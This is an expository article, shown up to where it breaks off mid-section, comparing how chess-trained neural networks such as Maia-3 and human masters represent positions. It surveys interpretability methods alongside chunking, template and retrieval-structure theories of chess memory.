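# Do neural networks trained on human chess games represent positions the way skilled players do?

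## What it means to represent a chess position

Chess players and chess-playing neural networks both have to turn an arrangement of pieces into a choice of move. A representation is the internal state, in a brain or a network, that stands for the position during this process. Psychologists have long argued that chess masters hold a position in mind as familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and as larger schemas with open slots, called templates. More recently, computer scientists have trained neural networks, such as the Maia family, to predict the moves people play, including their mistakes. Researchers can inspect every number inside these networks, so they can ask whether a system that copies human moves also represents positions as skilled humans do.

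### Three descriptions of one position

In 1938 the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot began asking players to think aloud while they chose a move for White in Position A, a middlegame position from one of his own games (de Groot, *Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978).

The simplest way to describe a chess position is to list the square each piece is on. Columns are lettered a to h, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. In one example, White has a king on g1, queen on d3, rooks on c1 and f1, bishops on a2 and g5, knights on c3 and e5, and pawns on a3, b2, d4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, queen on b6, rooks on c8 and f8, bishops on c6 and e7, knights on d5 and f6, and pawns on a7, b7, e6, f7, g6 and h7. This list of 28 pieces doesn't include any threats, weaknesses or plans, although they all follow from it.

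The grandmasters who looked at Position A hardly mentioned most of those squares. Max Euwe began with the isolated pawn on d4, which has no white pawn on either neighbouring column, and with White's greater freedom of movement. Salo Flohr named two openings from which the position could have come, one of them a form of the Queen's Gambit. The game had begun as a Queen's Gambit. He judged f6 weak and d5 a strong point, and thought White's chances lay in the attack and Black's in the endgame. The position reminded Alexander Alekhine of a tournament game between two other players.

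Euwe also noticed that the black knights on f6 and d5 were both "somewhat tied down", which is the most important feature of the position. Black's last move, queen to b6, left the d5 knight as the only defender of the bishop on e7. White's best move is to capture that knight with the bishop from a2. If the other knight recaptures, White's knight takes on d5 and attacks the queen. Black has to take back, and White's bishop on g5 then captures the undefended bishop on e7. Five or six pieces on different squares make up this one tactical fact. De Groot counted such sets of interacting pieces, castled king positions and pawn structures among the units in which a master perceives the board.

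De Groot warned that thinking aloud gives an incomplete account of a player's thoughts and could never be expected to reveal how the player pictures a position internally.

The third description comes from Maia-3, a network introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Maia-3 takes in the board as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square. Twelve numbers in each list stand for the twelve kinds of piece, six white and six black. An opposing knight stands on d5, so in that square's list the number for that piece is one and the other eleven are zero. Each list also holds the same information for the seven previous positions, and numbers that encode the two players' ratings.

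The network then transforms these lists in eight steps, or layers. The numbers it computes at a layer for a given position are its activations. In the largest version of Maia-3 there are 1,024 of them per square, so Position A becomes 65,536 numbers at every layer, none of which comes with a label. Maia-3 is a transformer, a design in which each layer does two things. Components called attention heads move information between squares, so that the numbers for f6 can come to reflect the bishop on g5. A second component then reworks each square's numbers separately. Both add their results to a running total, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write for layer $\ell$ as

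$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{second component's output}.$$

The network uses the last total to calculate a score for every pair of starting and destination squares (64 × 64), with a special provision for pawn promotions. White's best move in Position A, for example, is the pair a2 and d5. A standard formula then turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities that add up to one.

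Those probabilities depend on the ratings in the input. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, estimated from results. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Equally rated players can each expect to score 50%, while a player rated 100 points higher than the opponent can expect 64% and one rated 200 points higher can expect 76%. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so a 1500 on a website and a 1500 from a national federation represent different strengths. As a rough guide, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) puts an intermediate player in the United States federation at about 1200 and a local champion at about 2100, and notes that online ratings run higher. This makes it harder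 to compare people with networks, because Maia-3 learned from games on the website Lichess, whereas psychologists usually describe their subjects by title or federation rating, and de Groot's grandmasters played before the Elo system existed.

### Reading the activations

Researchers have three main ways of getting from 65,536 unlabelled numbers to a statement about chess.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one named concept from a network's activations. For the concept "White has an isolated pawn", a program can label thousands of positions yes or no, because the answer depends only on the board. A researcher runs the positions through the network, collects the activations at one layer, and fits a weighted sum of them to the labels. If the probe labels new positions correctly, the concept can be read from that layer's activations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*,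 McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied this method layer by layer to a network that had learned chess by playing against itself. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) drew up 172 yes-or-no concepts for Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3.

A probe can score well on a property that the network's layers haven't computed. For example, the positions of the pieces determine whether a pawn is isolated, so a powerful enough classifier could work this out from the raw board alone. This is one reason to keep probes simple and to compare each one with a probe trained on the network's input. If the probe trained on the activations is more accurate, the layers have done part of the computation.

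Even when a probe can recover a concept from a network, the network need not use that concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) gives an example from language networks, in which probes could recover a grammatical property that was of no use for the network's task. McGrath and colleagues say their chess probes measure correlation, not causation.

Probes also find only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse features avoid that restriction. Here the researcher trains a second network to rebuild the activations $h$ from a large stock of learned directions $\phi_i$, using only a few at a time:

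$$h \approx \sum_i a_i \phi_i, \quad \text{with almost every } a_i \text{ equal to zero on any one position.}$$

The method is not given any chess concepts, so the researcher looks at the positions where a given $a_i$ is largest and tries to judge what they have in common, perhaps a knight attacking two pieces at once. The set of features is also not unique. Known problems with the method, according to Barez and colleagues, include features that duplicate one another, split a concept into pieces, or change when training restarts from another random seed.

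Researchers have to interfere with the network to find out what information it uses. Ablation means removing a component's output, for instance by setting it to zero, and running the position again. If removing one attention head lowers the probability of the capture on d5 from 40% to 5%, that head contributed to the preference for the capture, though the drop alone doesn't show what information the head carried. If the probability doesn't change, the head may still have carried relevant information, because a transformer can hold the same information in several places and another copy may be enough to produce the same output. Machine-learning papers, including *Chessformer*, also use "ablation" for a different experiment, in which a network is retrained without one of its design elements.

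### Five criteria for "the same way"

Whether a network represents positions "the same way" as a skilled player is really several questions, and they can have different answers. Five of them are testable:

1. Information: the same facts about the position are present in both.
2. Grouping: both divide the position into the same units.
3. Similarity: both treat the same positions as alike.
4. Skill: both representations change in the same way as playing strength rises.
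5. Use: both draw on the representation in the same way to choose a move.

Information is the easiest criterion to meet, but it needs a fair comparison because networks and players are often given different information. Maia-3 receives the seven previous positions, while De Groot's players saw only the current one. One of them, Paul Keres, complained that he could not know what plans the original player had been following.

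Grouping is a stricter criterion than information, because a network that stores each piece separately would meet the information criterion but not this one. An ordinary probe is a poor test of grouping. In Position A, White's castled king is on g1, with a rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Even if a network recorded those five pieces separately, a probe for the whole group would succeed, because a weighted sum can add the five signals and pass a threshold only when all five are on. Better evidence would be a single feature that is active only when every piece in the group is in place, and that reappears when the researcher repeats the analysis from a different random seed.

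To see how similarity depends on the representation, imagine Position A with the black queen back on d8, where it stood a move earlier. Of the 28 pieces, 27 are on the same squares, and the isolated pawn and the long-term plans are unchanged. But the queen now defends the bishop on e7, so the combination no longer wins a piece. A representation built around pawn structure would put the two positions close together, while one built around immediate tactics would put them far apart. Researchers can record such distances for every pair in a set of positions, in a table called a dissimilarity matrix. They can then compare the table from a brain region with the table from a network layer without having to name any features. However, two tables can agree for a superficial reason, such as the number of pieces left on the board, even when the two systems choose their moves quite differently.

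The skill criterion is ambiguous for networks. A person gets stronger over years of practice, and their memory changes along the way. Maia-2 and Maia-3 can imitate a weaker or stronger player when a user changes the rating in the input, without any change to what the network has learned. Jiao and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for the weaker play. The activations might contain less chess knowledge, or they might contain the same knowledge but with less influence on the move. One could also compare a network early and late in its training, which is arguably closer to how a person learns.

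Use is the most demanding of the five. Philosophers have a related requirement for calling an internal state a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that the state carry information about something and that the system be able to exploit that information, and it treats a successful probe as a simple test of both. This requirement is weaker than use, because the later layers of a network could in principle read off the isolated pawn as a probe does and still give it no weight in the choice of move. Ablation can test whether a network uses the information, but researchers can't delete one chunk from a grandmaster's memory, so the evidence for humans has to be more indirect.

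### Human-like moves and human-like representations

None of the five criteria involves how often the network plays the human move. The usual measure of that is move-matching accuracy, which compares outputs by counting the share of positions in which the network's first choice is the move the person played. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, distinguishes functional similarity (of outputs) from representational similarity (of internal activations) and measures the two separately.

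A network's internal representation can be very different from what its output suggests. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) discusses a small network that draws a symmetrical picture of a skull by computing a colour for each point. After conventional training, the network usually has two unrelated pathways, each involved in drawing both sides of the face, even though the picture looks as though the network had captured the symmetry.

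In Position A, too, a network could match a player's choice without representing the position the same way. De Groot remarks that the capture on d5 is hard to consider because it gives up White's strong attacking bishop for a knight. A club player may pass over it for that reason. A network set to the club player's rating may also give the capture a low probability, but only because players at that level seldom made such captures in its training games. Its activations may contain nothing that corresponds to a reluctance to give up a good bishop.

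Conversely, a program might store positions in exactly the units a master uses, then search millions of continuations and choose moves that no person would find. Its move-matching accuracy would be poor even though it represented the position as a human does.

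## Chunks and templates in the memory of chess masters

De Groot doubted that thinking aloud could reveal how a player pictures a position, but he also studied this with a memory test. He showed players a position from a master game they didn't know, removed it after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked them to set it up from memory on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that Max Euwe placed 93% of the pieces correctly on average after looking for 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest player, a strong amateur, placed barely half. The paper compares four theories of how masters do this. Fernand Gobet co-authored one of them, template theory, and has run many of the experiments that test it, so his verdicts on its rivals call for some caution.

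The amateur's score is less impressive than it sounds. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that de Groot later pointed out that players could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up a typical master position. His later work ruled out a better sense of where pieces usually stand as the explanation for masters' scores, and he concluded that masters recognise particular formations.

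### Finding the edges of a chunk

William Chase and Herbert Simon tried to identify these formations. They tested only three players: a master, a Class A player (rated 1800 to 2000) and a beginner. They took 20 positions from published games, ten from the middlegame with 24 to 26 pieces and ten from the endgame with 12 to 15. They made eight more by scattering the pieces of real positions at random. In the memory task, a player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it. In the copying task, the player rebuilt a position while it stayed in view beside them, and a video camera recorded each glance at it.

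The table shows results of the memory task after a single five-second look. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) read the figures for random positions off the published graph, so those figures are approximate.

| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces correct, middlegame | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Pieces correct, endgame | 8 | 7 | 4 |
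| Pieces correct, random middlegame | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Pieces in the first chunk, middlegame | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Chunks recalled, middlegame | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The master recalled 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players recalled. Chase and Simon attributed this to their choice of positions, several of which came from the middle of an exchange. On nine positions from a puzzle book, none in mid-exchange, the master's score rose from 62% to 81%, and the other two players improved by about 15 percentage points each. The master recognised four of the nine games, but scored only slightly better on those (83%) than on the rest (79%).

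Chase and Simon identified chunks by timing the gaps between piece placements. In the copying task, players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces they had taken in at the same glance. When they looked back at the original before placing the next piece, the gap averaged about three seconds. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance, so in the memory task they counted pieces placed within two seconds of each other as part of the same chunk. They took a longer pause to mean that the player was recalling another chunk.

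If the assumption holds, pieces on either side of a short gap should be more closely related than pieces on either side of a long one. Chase and Simon noted whether the pieces in each successive pair shared a colour or a type, stood on adjacent squares, or attacked or defended one another. One common combination of these relations, which consists almost entirely of pawns standing side by side, accounted for 21.6% of the short gaps in the memory task but 1.3% of the long ones. A random order would produce 1%. Pairs with no relation made up 3% of short gaps and 26% of long ones. The relations within a glance also closely matched those across short gaps in recall, with a correlation of 0.89, so the two tasks seem to identify the same units.

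The pattern of relations between pieces within a chunk was nearly identical for all three players. The master's chunks were larger, at least the first few on each board, and the master took each one in faster when copying a position.

Sixty of the master's 77 chunks in 14 positions were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. Chase and Simon also looked for the strongest attacks on these boards and found 18. In 11 of these, the master had put at least two of the attackers in one chunk, but that chunk rarely included the pieces under attack. The winning combination in Position A involves pieces of both colours, so a player who sees it has probably put it together from several chunks.

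The master recalled more chunks than weaker players did, which went against the theory. If masters have ordinary short-term memories and fill them with bigger chunks, they should recall the same number of chunks as anyone else. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger groups, or might be working out some of the pieces and guessing well.

The two-second boundary has held up better. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) repeated the experiments with different apparatus and found much the same gaps and relations, although its masters used substantially larger chunks. Gobet also describes experiments in which players saw a position piece by piece and remembered it better when the pieces arrived in Chase and Simon's groups than when they arrived column by column or at random. In one experiment, they did better than players who saw the whole board for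 the same total time. This support is useful because it doesn't rely on pauses.

### From a castled king to a move

Chase and Simon proposed chunking theory to explain how a player finds these groups so quickly. The theory centers on the discrimination net, a branching series of tests on what the player sees, in which each path ends at a stored chunk.

When the player looks at White's castled king in Position A, the first test is whether the king is on g1. It is, which leads to a branch with a test for a rook on f1, then for pawns on f2, g2 and h2. All five pieces are there, so the route ends at a familiar chunk. In the theory, each test takes about 10 milliseconds, so all five take about 50. The order of the tests is only illustrative, since each player's net depends on what that player has seen.

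Black's king on g8 has a similar shelter, with a rook on f8 and pawns on f7 and h7, but the third pawn is on g6 instead of g7. A test for a pawn on g7 fails, so the pattern goes down another branch to a different chunk.

The player holds a pointer to each chunk in short-term memory, rather than these ten pieces themselves. Each pointer takes up one place, however many pieces the chunk contains. In the original theory, short-term memory has room for about seven chunks. To rebuild the board, the player follows each pointer to its chunk in long-term memory and sets out the pieces, which explains why the pieces come in rapid bursts.

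A chunk can also suggest a move. With the pawn on g6, no black pawn guards f6 or h6, and Salo Flohr judged f6 to be weak. A master who has met this formation many times might have linked it to putting a piece on one of those squares, for example by moving the bishop from g5 to h6, where it attacks the rook. In the theory, recognising the chunk is the condition and the move is the action it triggers. The player then imagines the move on an internal picture of the board, which Chase and Simon called the mind's eye, and the changed picture goes through the net again. New chunks suggest new moves, and the search continues. Bishop to h6 isn't the best move in Position A, so recognition alone would not be enough here.

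Learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. When a pattern reaches the end of a route through the net and differs from what is stored there, the learner can add a new branch, so the net grows with experience.

In 1973, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer program called MAPP, which implemented part of the theory, to estimate how many chunks a grandmaster needs. MAPP learned patterns from chess positions. In a recall test, it picked out the most noticeable pieces, ran each one with its neighbours through a discrimination net, stored pointers to the chunks it found, and rebuilt the board from them. According to Gobet, it recalled fewer pieces than masters and more than Class A players, and it tended to place the same groups of pieces as people did. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from the program's performance that a grandmaster's recall would require between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.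 Later writers often quote 50,000. Simon and Chase compared this estimate with the number of words a competent English speaker knows.

This estimate is loose and assumes that the program recognises patterns as people do. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, mention a later figure of 300,000, also from simulations, and describe all such numbers as indirect. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that about 2,500 chunks would be enough if one chunk could represent the same pattern in either colour and in different parts of the board, but researchers dispute whether chunks are that abstract.

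Simon and Chase also thought that a player would need at least ten years, or roughly 10,000 hours of practice, to learn so many patterns. But at eight seconds each, 100,000 chunks would take only about 222 hours to learn. Players must spend most of the ten years on other things, such as encountering the rarer patterns and learning how to respond to them. Gobet's explanation is that players must also learn moves, plans and the links between these and their chunks.

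### Interference and several boards at once

If learning a new chunk takes eight seconds, a player who sees a board for only five doesn't have time to learn one. Everything the player remembers about the position should then be in short-term memory, and any other task that needs short-term memory should displace it.

Neil Charness tested this in 1976 by making players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and giving some of them another task in the meantime. They took longer to place the first piece, but their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even finding the best move in a different position, or naming its pieces, reduced recall only slightly. The same technique causes far greater losses when people memorize nonsense syllables.

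Later experimenters showed players several boards in a row. Gobet and Simon used up to five, for five seconds each, and another team used up to nine, for eight seconds each. As the number of boards increased, players recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces but more pieces in total. Most could recall four or five boards with reasonable accuracy. One player, whom Gobet and Simon trained to associate each position with the name of a famous player, could rebuild nine boards and place as many as 160 pieces correctly, compared with at most 35 pieces in seven chunks of four or five.

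Chunking theory can account for this if masters have much larger chunks, so that one pointer covers most of a board. Some evidence supports this, since Gobet and Simon found chunks of up to 15 pieces in the several-board experiment. But large patterns are rare. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 common arrangements around the white king, 20 around the black king and 50 common pawn structures in the centre. A player who stores them separately needs 90 chunks, but storing every combination as a single chunk takes 20 × 20 × 50, or 20,000, and still leaves out most of the pieces.

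### Template slots

Gobet and Simon's 1996 template theory avoids this problem by leaving parts of the pattern open. A template has a fixed core, which is a large chunk, and slots for the details that vary within that type of position. A slot can hold a piece's square, a likely move, a plan or a tactical feature, and it may have a default value. Filling a slot takes a second or less, much less time than learning a new chunk.

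Slots develop from the discrimination net. If a player has studied many positions with White's isolated pawn on d4, the net might have a chunk for what they have in common. Separate branches below that chunk might test for the white queen on d3, e2 and b3. According to the theory, when enough branches test for the same kind of piece or the same square, a slot replaces the repeated tests. A master could then store much of Position A as "isolated queen's pawn, white queen on d3, white bishop on g5, black queen on b6", with one pointer to the template.

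This explains how players can still remember positions despite interference. The contents of the slots are in long-term memory, so a second task can't simply push them out, and a player memorizing several boards needs to keep only one template for each. Gobet and Simon also found that players remembered the first and last boards best, which suggests they used both long-term and short-term memory. The revised theory puts the capacity of visual short-term memory at about three chunks instead of seven, so templates must account for even more of what players remember.

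Templates are also consistent with the way masters talk about positions. A master who recognises a template can recall the opening it comes from and the usual plans, and can also recall the template from the name of the opening. Nancy Cooke and colleagues found that a verbal description of a position helped players more if they heard it before seeing the board than afterwards. If the description brings a template to mind, players can spend the viewing time filling in its slots.

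The theory is awkward for the similarity criterion because Position A and its variant with the black queen on d8 could fit the same template and differ in only one slot, even though the combination works only in Position A. A master who noticed this tactical difference might record it in another slot, but the mechanism does not guarantee this.

### How CHREST learns and what it fits

CHREST, the program that implements template theory, scans positions from master games with a simulated eye. The eye moves between salient pieces, and the chunks CHREST has already stored partly guide it. CHREST sorts the pieces in view through its discrimination net, then either adds a branch, which takes eight seconds on its internal clock, or adds information to an existing chunk, which takes about one second. A chunk becomes a template when it meets the conditions for slots. Researchers can stop the training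 earlier or later to produce nets of different sizes, which simulate players of different strengths.

*A computer model of chess memory* (Gobet, 1993) describes an early version of the model, which simulated the recall of game positions, random positions, several boards in succession, and boards reflected in a mirror. Gobet later reported a good fit for the several-board task. Another version, which had no templates, reproduced players' eye movements in considerable detail. Its success supports chunks but is little evidence for or against slots.

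Exposure time offers a more quantitative test. Gobet and Simon showed positions for anything from one second to 60, and found that recall followed a simple curve. If $P$ is the percentage of pieces correct after $t$ seconds, then

$$P = 100 - B e^{-c(t-1)}.$$

Here $100 - B$ is the percentage of pieces a player places after one second, and $c$ is the rate at which further time helps. Both were higher for stronger players. Masters placed about 70% of the pieces after one second and nearly 90% after two. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* (2000) tested CHREST at the same range of exposure times and compared its results with people's.

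CHREST also makes the non-obvious prediction that players will recall far less of a position when the pieces stand on the intersections between squares. The program has to move each piece back to the centre of a square in its mind's eye before it can recognise a chunk, which takes time. In *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, Gobet tested this on 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, and they recalled these positions much less well than normal ones.

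### The small advantage on random positions

Psychology textbooks often say that a master's advantage in recalling positions disappears when the pieces are placed at random. This claim is largely based on Chase and Simon's study of three players, in which the master recalled random positions worst.

Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, each experiment would be a coin toss, and the chance of at least 12 wins out of 13 would be

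$$\frac{13 + 1}{2^{13}} \approx 0.0017.$$

After a five-second look at a random position, masters place about 5.5 pieces correctly and the weakest players about 2.6. Players rated 400 points higher place roughly one more piece correctly on a random board, compared with five more on a board from a game. Most of the individual experiments had not found a statistically significant difference between skill levels on random positions, probably because they had few subjects and the effect is small.

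Charness suggested that masters might guess more often or better. If they guessed more often, they should also put more pieces on the wrong squares, but they don't. In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments, masters misplaced an average of 1.0 piece per random board, compared with 3.1 for the next group down and 3.4 for Class A players, though these differences were not significant.

Chunking theory can explain why stronger players recall even random positions better. A random board contains a few familiar patterns by accident, such as two pawns side by side, and a player who has learned more chunks will recognise more of them. In simulations, recall of random positions rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks the program had learned. Gobet and Simon also mention the possibility that masters know the geometry of the board better and can use it to link pieces in unfamiliar arrangements.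 Both explanations could be true.

Shuffling a real position moves the pieces to random squares but leaves a normal set of pieces, and some critics thought this might explain why masters still do better. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, therefore randomised positions in several different ways for 36 players of widely varying strength. Stronger players again recalled more, as template theory predicts. Most of the master's advantage still depends on realistic positions, as the textbook version says.

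### Recall without chess skill

If chunks come from exposure to positions, a person should be able to acquire them without learning to play. Gobet and Jackson's *In Search of Templates* tested this with two psychology students who didn't know the rules of chess. In each of 15 sessions, the students studied 20 positions from master games for 90 seconds apiece. They then took a test in which they saw positions, most of them new, for five seconds each.

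The two students' recall of game positions improved quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves that best fit their scores are $18.1 \times N^{0.24}$ and $17.7 \times N^{0.32}$ per cent, where $N$ is the session number. By the last session these curves reach about 35% and 42%, around the level of Chase and Simon's Class A player on the first set of middlegames. Neither student improved significantly on random positions. Their largest chunks in the tests grew from about four and six pieces to eight or nine. They seldom recalled more than three chunks from a board, which agrees with the revised capacity of short-term memory.

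Gobet and Jackson trained CHREST on the same positions as the students, for the same amount of time, without adjusting any parameters. It acquired about 4,800 chunks and 107 templates in one run and 5,800 chunks and 111 templates in the other. Its recall was reasonably close to the students', but its largest chunks were too small and it learned too slowly, especially compared with the second student.

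This study's evidence for templates is weaker than its title implies. About half of the students' larger groups in training, and 30% in the tests, shared at least four pieces with one of the program's templates. But most of the shared pieces belonged to the template's core. One student hardly ever placed a piece that the program kept in a slot, and for the other the share was about a quarter. Ordinary large chunks would explain most of these matches equally well.

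The students show more clearly that a person can group pieces into large units without knowing how any of them move. They were learning regularities in the positions that masters reach. Gobet and Jackson also mention an earlier study, by Anders Ericsson and M. S. Harris, in which a novice learned to recall game positions as well as a master. So a good memory for positions, or a set of large chunks, doesn't make anyone a strong player. A chunk satisfies the use criterion only if it affects the choice of move.

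There is some evidence that chess skill depends partly on knowledge of particular kinds of position. Chassy and Gobet describe a study of players who specialised in particular openings. In both recall and problem-solving, the specialists performed about 200 rating points better on positions from their own openings than on positions from others. General intelligence or skill at calculation can't explain the difference, because the same players were tested on both kinds of position.

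A rough human equivalent of ablation is to occupy part of a player's mind with a second task. Trevor Robbins and colleagues had players do this while they looked at a position. A spatial task cut their recall by more than two thirds and their performance on chess problems by about a third, while a verbal task made little difference to either. Players therefore seem to use some of the same spatial abilities to remember a position and to find a move in it. This method is far cruder than removing one attention head, because it disrupts a general ability and doesn't show which chunks, if any, the player was using.

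### Holding's case for search and general knowledge

Dennis Holding rejected chunks altogether. His SEEK theory (search, evaluation, knowledge) holds that masters are stronger because they look further ahead, judge the resulting positions better and know more about chess in general. In his account, they remember the gist of a new position, largely in words, as a set of familiar themes or a variation on a prototype.

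The best argument for SEEK is that masters talk and think this way. In one guessing game, weak players tried to identify a hidden position by asking where single pieces stood, whereas experts asked about plans, evaluations and how the game had gone. Players who don't expect a memory test also remember a position better after looking for the best move than after counting the pieces on white and black squares. In a questionnaire study that Chassy and Gobet cite, verbal knowledge of chess accounted for 48% of the variation in playing strength, although only three of the players were masters or better.

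Holding was also right that search matters. Studies after De Groot's, with a wider range of players, found that stronger players search more. De Groot had found little difference in how far ahead strong and weaker players looked, but his weaker players were already very good. Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet showed that how much experts search depends on the difficulty of the position. Experts calculate a great deal in complicated positions, but rely mostly on recognition in simple ones or when short of time.

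SEEK is weaker as a theory of memory. It does not obviously explain why stronger players also remember random positions better, since these have no gist. Nor does it easily explain how quickly players memorize positions. In one experiment, Class A players saw common patterns of eight white pieces on a small board for 150 milliseconds and remembered 6.7 of the pieces, while players in the lowest group remembered 4.5. That is hardly enough time to put anything into words, and if players stored positions verbally, Robbins's verbal task should have impaired their memory far more. Gobet mainly objects that Holding never specified how a player finds the right prototype or learns a new one, which makes SEEK hard to test. Template theory has since incorporated much of what made SEEK attractive, with templates serving as prototypes.

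### Ericsson and Kintsch's mental board

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that experts in effect have a larger working memory than other people, because they learn to store new information in long-term memory almost at once. They do so using a retrieval structure, a stable set of mental cues that they attach new information to. People use one when they memorise a long list by imagining its items in the rooms of a familiar house. For a chess master, the structure would be a mental board with 64 squares.

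This theory explains why tasks unrelated to chess interfered so little with recall in Charness's experiment, since the position was already in long-term memory. It also fits an experiment by Ericsson and William Oliver, in which a strong player followed a 40-move game without seeing the board, at about two seconds per move. He could then name the piece on any square in about two seconds, with more than 95% accuracy. In another test, he memorised two positions. He needed about one second per square when the questions dealt with one board and then the other, but 1.9 seconds when they alternated and 2.4 when the order was random. Ericsson took this to mean that the player had a single mental board, which could hold only one position at a time.

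Gobet replies that two templates would produce the same delay whenever the player switched between them. The study had one subject and didn't include random positions, which could have separated the two explanations. A single mental board is also hard to reconcile with Charness's finding that work on a second chess position did little harm to memory of the first, or with players' recall of four or five boards in a row. Ericsson and Kintsch allow that players also store a position by linking it to what they already know, which might explain both results, but they don't specify how long this takes. Players with a slot for every square should be able to fill it with any piece, but even masters can place only about 17 of the 26 pieces on a random board after studying it for a minute. Chase and Simon's master remembered only about eight pieces from endgames that had no more than 15. The timing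 is also suspect, because storing 32 pieces in five seconds allows about 160 milliseconds for each, and the other memory experts Ericsson had studied needed at least a second per item.

These objections are strong if the retrieval structure is a mental board that stores one piece per square. They are weaker if it holds whole patterns, which is another way to read Ericsson and Kintsch. But then the player has to recognise the patterns first, and chunks were meant to explain that recognition. Gobet and Simon borrowed the idea of a retrieval structure for their templates, which allow fast storage only in positions of a familiar type.

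Maia-3 is closer to the mental board in one respect, because it keeps separate numbers for each square. This layout doesn't show how the network groups the pieces, since the numbers for g1 can also come to reflect the pieces around a king castled there.

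## Whether a chunk records squares or relations

In chunking and template theory, a chunk is a set of pieces on particular squares. Holding thought it might record only how the pieces are related, for example that a king stands behind three pawns with a rook beside it, and his low estimate of the number of chunks depended on this idea. Psychologists still disagree about which view is right, so there is no settled human standard for judging how a network groups pieces.

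Simon and Gilmartin's program MAPP stored patterns by location, but it already treated identical white and black patterns as one chunk. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, therefore reject Holding's claim that ignoring colour would halve the program's estimate. They also give a chess reason for recording squares. On an otherwise empty board, a white bishop on e3 defended by a pawn on d2 controls nine squares. If the bishop is on h7 and the pawn on g6, the bishop is still defended but controls only one square.

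### Shifted and mirrored boards

Pertti Saariluoma tested the location view by cutting positions into four quarters and swapping two of them. His players, rated from about 1400 to 2200, saw each board for five seconds. They remembered the unmoved quarters well but the swapped quarters worse than random positions. When he moved all four quarters, they recalled the boards about as well as random ones. The attacks and defences inside each quarter hadn't changed, so recall should have been better if chunks recorded only relations.

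Two other explanations are possible. Players may have ignored a swapped quarter because it looks wrong at a glance, with white pieces where black ones usually stand. Swapping also breaks the relations between pieces in neighbouring quarters. Saariluoma addressed both problems in his next experiment by building boards from quarters of four different positions, each kept in its original corner. Players recalled these hybrids about as well as real positions, even though the relations across the boundaries were broken. The hybrids also didn't belong to any familiar type of position, so players seem to have managed without a template for the whole board.

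Gobet and Simon instead changed the squares and kept every relation between the pieces. They showed 25 players normal positions and positions with the White and Black set-ups exchanged, left and right reversed, or both. The table gives the percentage of pieces that players placed correctly after seeing each position for five seconds.

| | Left and right unchanged | Left and right reversed |
|---|---|---|
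| Masters | 77.3 | 62.9 |
| Experts | 49.7 | 38.6 |
| Class A players | 34.5 | 27.5 |

When left and right were reversed, players' recall fell by 10.3 percentage points on average. Recall by a simplified version of CHREST, which stored only pieces on specific squares, fell by 11.4 points. Swapping White's and Black's set-ups did not reliably change the players' recall and lowered the program's by about two points. The location view can explain this contrast, because both sides usually castle towards the h-column, so only the left-right reversal usually moves the kings to an unfamiliar side. In 10,500 games that Gobet and Simon checked, 82% of White's kings were on the three columns nearest that edge after 20 moves, and 10% were on the three nearest the opposite edge.

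The close match with CHREST supports the location view, but the players kept most of their recall when positions were reversed. Masters still placed 63% of the pieces correctly, far more than on random boards. Relational chunks aren't needed to explain this, since CHREST had none and also did much better on reversed positions than on random ones. Many small patterns are common on both sides of the board.

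A reversal also changes the direction of relations. A pawn that defended a bishop from the left now defends it from the right, so a relational chunk that includes direction would no longer match. Gobet and Simon acknowledge that none of their changes avoids this problem. Gobet later ran an experiment that comes closer to avoiding it, with pieces placed on the intersections between squares. Every piece shifts by the same half-square, so all the directions stay the same. Recall also fell sharply in this experiment, but players may also find it harder to see which pieces attack which on such a strange board.

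Gobet and Simon deliberately tested extreme versions of the two views, and they accept that masters have some general chunks. For example, the concept of a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, applies anywhere on the board. They argue that players recognise specific chunks faster, because with a general one they must still work out which pieces and squares are involved. If so, a five-second memory test will mostly detect specific chunks. A chunk tied to particular squares could also lead a player to a general idea, such as attacking the king, and a recall test wouldn't show this.

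### Positions that look different but are strategically alike

Supporters of the relational view have looked for evidence that players remember what the pieces do. McGregor and Howes (2002), in *The role of attack and defence semantics in skilled players' memory*, focused on which pieces attack and defend which. Linhares and Brum (2007), in *Understanding Our Understanding of Strategic Scenarios*, considered the more abstract role each piece plays in a position.

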